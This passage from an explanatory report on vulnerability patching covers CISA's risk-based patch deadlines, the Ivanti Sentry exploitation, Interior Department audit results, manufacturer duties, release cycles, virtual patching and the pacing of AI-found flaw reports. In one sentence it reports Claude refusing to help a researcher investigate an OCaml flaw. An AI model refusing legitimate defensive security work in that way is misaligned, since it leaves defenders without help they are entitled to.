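| One day after the listing | 3 | 1 |
| Three days after the advisory | 3 | 1 |

An agency that used all the time allowed would have been exposed for three days instead of 14, but attackers needed only hours. An agency that recorded the flaw on its dashboard on the day of the advisory could have had an earlier deadline, but it would still have come after the first back doors appeared.

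Installing the fix does not necessarily remove a back door, so the directive also requires a check for break-ins. The check has to begin before the repair, because restarting a machine erases the evidence in its memory. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's suggested timetable. Within two hours of a listing, staff decide whether they need to investigate. Within 24 hours they collect evidence and install critical patches, and within 72 hours they report their findings. An agency needs skilled people on call at weekends to meet this timetable.

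Ivanti disputed how much danger there had been. According to SecurityWeek's *Ivanti Sentry Exploitation Attempts Hitting Honeypots*, the company said that CISA had listed the flaw because of attacks on decoys, and that the attack required access to a management port that owners should never open to the internet. Shadowserver warned that the other 17 gateways were probably compromised too and that its scans had missed some (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *CVE-2026-10520 Exploited*). Its statement doesn't identify any of the owners, so some of the 19 may have been decoys. The attack clearly worked on exposed gateways within about two days, but the number of real victims is unknown.

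Such speed is common among the flaws that attackers do exploit. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) examined 1,632 exploited flaws in a European database and found that the time to act had shrunk to days. Nearly all the records came from CISA's catalogue, so this is not independent confirmation.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (law firm Wiley Rein, 2026) calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and criticizes the directive for not covering flaws with no patch. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the timelines in full, so it is too early to judge how many will meet them.

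### What agencies did under the earlier deadlines

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order that created the KEV catalogue, usually gave agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw. CISA could set a shorter deadline. Before the new directive, it allowed only four days for another exploited Ivanti flaw, according to CRN's *CISA Orders Rapid Patching For ‘Critical’ Ivanti Mobile Management Flaw*. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

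According to CISA's own 2023 figures, reported by SecurityWeek, the share of catalogued flaws exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The difference suggests that a binding order helps, but the groups may have started from different levels, and federal agencies also received scanning tools and other support. CISA told Congress that agencies fixed catalogued flaws an average of nine days sooner than other flaws, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems, The Record reports.

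Organisations outside CISA's authority also fix flaws listed in its catalogue sooner than unlisted ones. *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by the security-ratings company Bitsight, found that half of the listed flaws were gone within 175 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. Some owners probably use the catalogue as a warning, though many might have acted anyway after news of an attack.

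The results were much worse at the Department of the Interior. DOI OIG, the department's internal watchdog, examined records up to July 2023 in *The U.S. Department of the Interior Information Systems at Increased Risk* (2025). It found 9,384 cases of catalogued flaws that were at least 30 days past CISA's deadline. Of these, 4,634 were at least a year late, up from 411 twelve months earlier.

That elevenfold rise is partly due to the catalogue's age. CISA created it in November 2021 and gave agencies two weeks or six months to fix each flaw, depending on the flaw's age. Most of the earliest deadlines could not be a year overdue until the period the watchdog studied. Still, a deadline alone did not get the work done in those 4,634 cases.

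The department's bureaus performed very differently under the same deadline. The Bureau of Land Management had almost nine times as many year-late cases per device as the National Park Service. It owned about 19% of the department's devices but had 50% of those cases, while the National Park Service owned 27% of the devices and had 8% of the cases. The Bureau of Land Management blamed "priorities and lack of resources". Another bureau still had machines on the network that it thought it had retired, and staff in the secretary's office were unsure who was responsible for which machines.

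The Park Service had added its own scanning tools, and the watchdog said they gave it a better view of its network. Better scanning takes money and staff, but it may help a neglected bureau more than a shorter deadline would. The department also had no complete list of its internet-facing systems. The new ranking depends on knowing which systems these are, so CISA now requires agencies to identify and label them (CISA, 2026).

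### Deadlines for manufacturers

A patching deadline for owners doesn't help someone whose router has no update. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts some duties on manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Their duties to patch and handle flaws start on 11 December 2027.

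Sistany points out that when a manufacturer finds a flaw and leaves it unfixed, the reporting duty applies only once somebody exploits it. The later rules require manufacturers to have a working process for handling flaws, but not to fix every known flaw before a product goes on sale. Sistany suggests that buyers ask for the manufacturer's release coverage, the share of confirmed flaws it fixed before shipping. A manufacturer that confirmed 200 flaws and fixed 150 has 75% coverage and ships a product with 50 known flaws.

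This would help owners choose suppliers before they depend on one, but a manufacturer could easily inflate the figure by looking for fewer flaws. Sistany therefore wants the scope of the search published with the figure. Buyers would also need to know how serious the remaining flaws were.

### Releasing fixes more often

Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week release cycle. If fixes are ready at random times, the average wait for a release is half the cycle, so moving from four weeks to two cuts the average wait from 14 days to seven.

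More frequent releases help most when a fix is public in a project's main branch but not yet released. Releasing the fix a week sooner spares even the quickest owner a week of exposure.

Owners who install updates slowly gain less from more frequent releases. If an owner takes 60 days to install each release, the average time from finished fix to installation falls from 74 days to 67. An owner who installs updates only once every four weeks may gain nothing, because a release issued between installation dates has to wait for the next one. Installing every release doubles the number of rounds from 13 to 26 a year, and may also double the number of restarts that a hospital has to approve.

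Smaller releases also make it easier to find the change that broke something. But nobody has measured whether shorter cycles lead owners to install fixes sooner. Kenna's data on Microsoft flaws support predictable schedules and automatic distribution, but not releasing every two weeks instead of every month.

Vendors avoid most of this delay when they install updates themselves, as Mozilla does for desktop Firefox. They can't do this for unsupported products, machines cut off from the vendor's servers, or medical equipment whose manufacturer must approve updates first.

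### Blocking the attack or isolating the machine

When no fix is available, or an owner cannot install one yet, a firewall or similar device can block messages that look like an attack on the flaw. Security companies call this virtual patching. For the 1996 flaw in the phf program, such a filter could have rejected any request to phf that contained a newline character. This leaves the software unchanged, so the owner does not need to restart it or wait for the manufacturer to release a fix.

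The filter has to recognise an attack to block it, and attackers can change the attack's form. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the ways to exploit a flaw, and an attacker tries different ones at random. The chance that it blocks every attempt is 60% after 10 attempts and 36% after 20. A broader filter would catch more attacks but might also block legitimate users. Some filters cannot inspect encrypted traffic, and a filter at the edge of a network does not stop an attacker who is already inside.

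Companies that sell these filters often report how many attacks they blocked, which is a poor measure of how many break-ins they prevented. CrowdSec blocked its first attempt to exploit the PHP flaws more than three hours before the fix came out, so a filter can act quickly, but many of the attempts it blocked that week would probably have failed without one. Comparing break-ins at similar servers with and without the filter would give better evidence.

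Closing off access is more reliable because it does not depend on recognising an attack. Owners of Ivanti Sentry could protect themselves by keeping the management port off the internet or by requiring each connecting device to prove its identity with a certificate. This caused little disruption because phones could still use the gateway. If the vulnerable part of a product is the one customers use, closing it means shutting down the service.

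CISA's ranking often gives owners who use this kind of protection more time to patch. Taking a machine off the internet extends the deadline in six of the eight combinations of the other three answers. For a flaw that is not in the catalogue but attackers can automate to gain total control, the limit rises from three days to 60. If attackers are already using that flaw and CISA has listed it, the limit stays at three days, because an intruder elsewhere on the network could still reach the machine.

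Isolation is also the last resort when a product will never get a fix. The 2021 directive required agencies to remove such products from their networks if they contained a catalogued flaw. In January 2024, CISA gave agencies three days to disconnect all systems running vulnerable remote-access software, according to DOI OIG. A hospital that disconnects a scanner may have to move its images by hand, and a household that disconnects its router loses the internet. Home routers are also hard to shield with a filter, because they are usually the outermost device the household controls.

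In Faghani's simulation, dividing a network into sections reduced risk less than doubling remediation capacity did. However, it can protect old equipment that extra patching staff would not help.

### Reporting flaws at the pace of repair

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Suppose a finder has 100 flaws to report to a maintainer who has 60 hours a month for security work. Each flaw takes three hours to assess and three to fix, so all the work takes ten months. If the maintainer assesses every report before fixing any, the first fix comes after five months and the average flaw waits seven and a half. If the finder instead sends ten reports a month, fixes begin in the first month and the average flaw waits five months.

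The finder also has to send the worst flaws first, which is difficult because AI models and maintainers often disagree about severity. If the order is random, the worst flaw waits an average of five months under the slower schedule, about as long as it would if the maintainer read everything first. The finder could reduce this problem by sending a short summary of every flaw, then full reports at an agreed pace, provided the summaries are accurate.

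Attackers don't wait while reports to a maintainer are delayed. This is a weak objection to delay when the maintainer is already working at full capacity, but a much stronger one when the maintainer could get outside help or when a delayed flaw is serious enough to justify dropping other work. Delay also keeps owners from isolating vulnerable systems, since nobody has told them about the flaw.

A store of unreported flaws is dangerous. Sistany argues that a manufacturer's list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is worth more to an attacker than its source code, because somebody has already done the searching. The same applies to a finder's list, so anyone who delays reports has to protect them well. Delaying reports also has little effect if other people are reporting the same flaws to the maintainer.

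Searching more slowly is a different policy from reporting more slowly. A slower search saves defenders money and work, but leaves flaws in place that attackers may find. Sistany argues more narrowly that once a company has more findings than it can handle, it should put its next spending into fixing them. This argument bears on buying a fifth scanner, but not a first. The exception is a tool that catches mistakes while programmers are still writing the code, when they are cheapest to fix.

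### Giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing is meant to address the objection that attackers do not wait. It gives defenders a head start, but the value of that head start depends on how much they can repair and how many patches they can install in that time.

Suppose attackers get a comparable model six months after defenders do, and a flaw takes two months to find and fix. Owners then have about four months to install the fix. With a half-life of 43 days, 14% of systems are still unfixed when attackers catch up, and with a half-life of 232 days, 69% are. If the maintainer needs more than six months to release a fix, no owner can install it before attackers catch up.

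Early access therefore suits companies that can fix their own code and get the fixes to customers quickly, like many of the 13 Glasswing organisations that Mosk studied. Giving overloaded open-source projects a model, but not the people to check its findings, would mainly lengthen their queues.

The head start can also be shorter than planned. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found attackers using illegally resold access to commercial models, and a rival company may release a comparable model. Restrictions can hinder defenders too, as when Claude refused to help Madhavapeddy investigate the OCaml flaw.

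Choosing who gets access is also difficult. A company that chooses its partners by how widely people use their software can protect many users at once, but it leaves out small suppliers whose products may be just as important to a hospital or a power station. Wider access brings in more defenders but also makes leaks more likely.

### Preparing for a wave of patches

In May 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to prepare for a wave of patches. Organisations can do much of that preparation before anyone knows which flaws will be published. At the Australian health service, staff lost weeks waiting for others to approve a restart or a change of schedule. An organisation can agree in advance who may approve an urgent restart, which services can go down at night, and how to restore a machine if a patch breaks it. It can also list its software and shut off connections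 it does not need.

Practising on an ordinary update would show whether the plan works. A large company can do this every month, but it has to pay for spare machines, backups and staff on call. These resources also reduce the harm from a rushed patch, so they are useful even when there is no emergency.

A business with no security staff cannot follow CISA's 72-hour timetable. Wiley Rein's lawyers warn that people may wrongly treat the new deadlines as a standard for every organisation. A small firm can turn on automatic updates, replace equipment that no longer gets them, and block internet access to the control pages of its router and cameras. It can also keep a backup disconnected from its main network, so that a failed update or break-in does not destroy its only copy of its records.

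A small firm can also pay another company to run its email, website or accounts. The provider then installs fixes on the servers, though the firm still has to update its own laptops and phones. Many customers may benefit from one skilled team, but they also share its failures, as Microsoft's email customers did in November. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, requires new rules on handling flaws by 7 December, to match CISA's directive. A small firm that uses one of these services may get faster fixes without managing them, but it should check that its version is covered.
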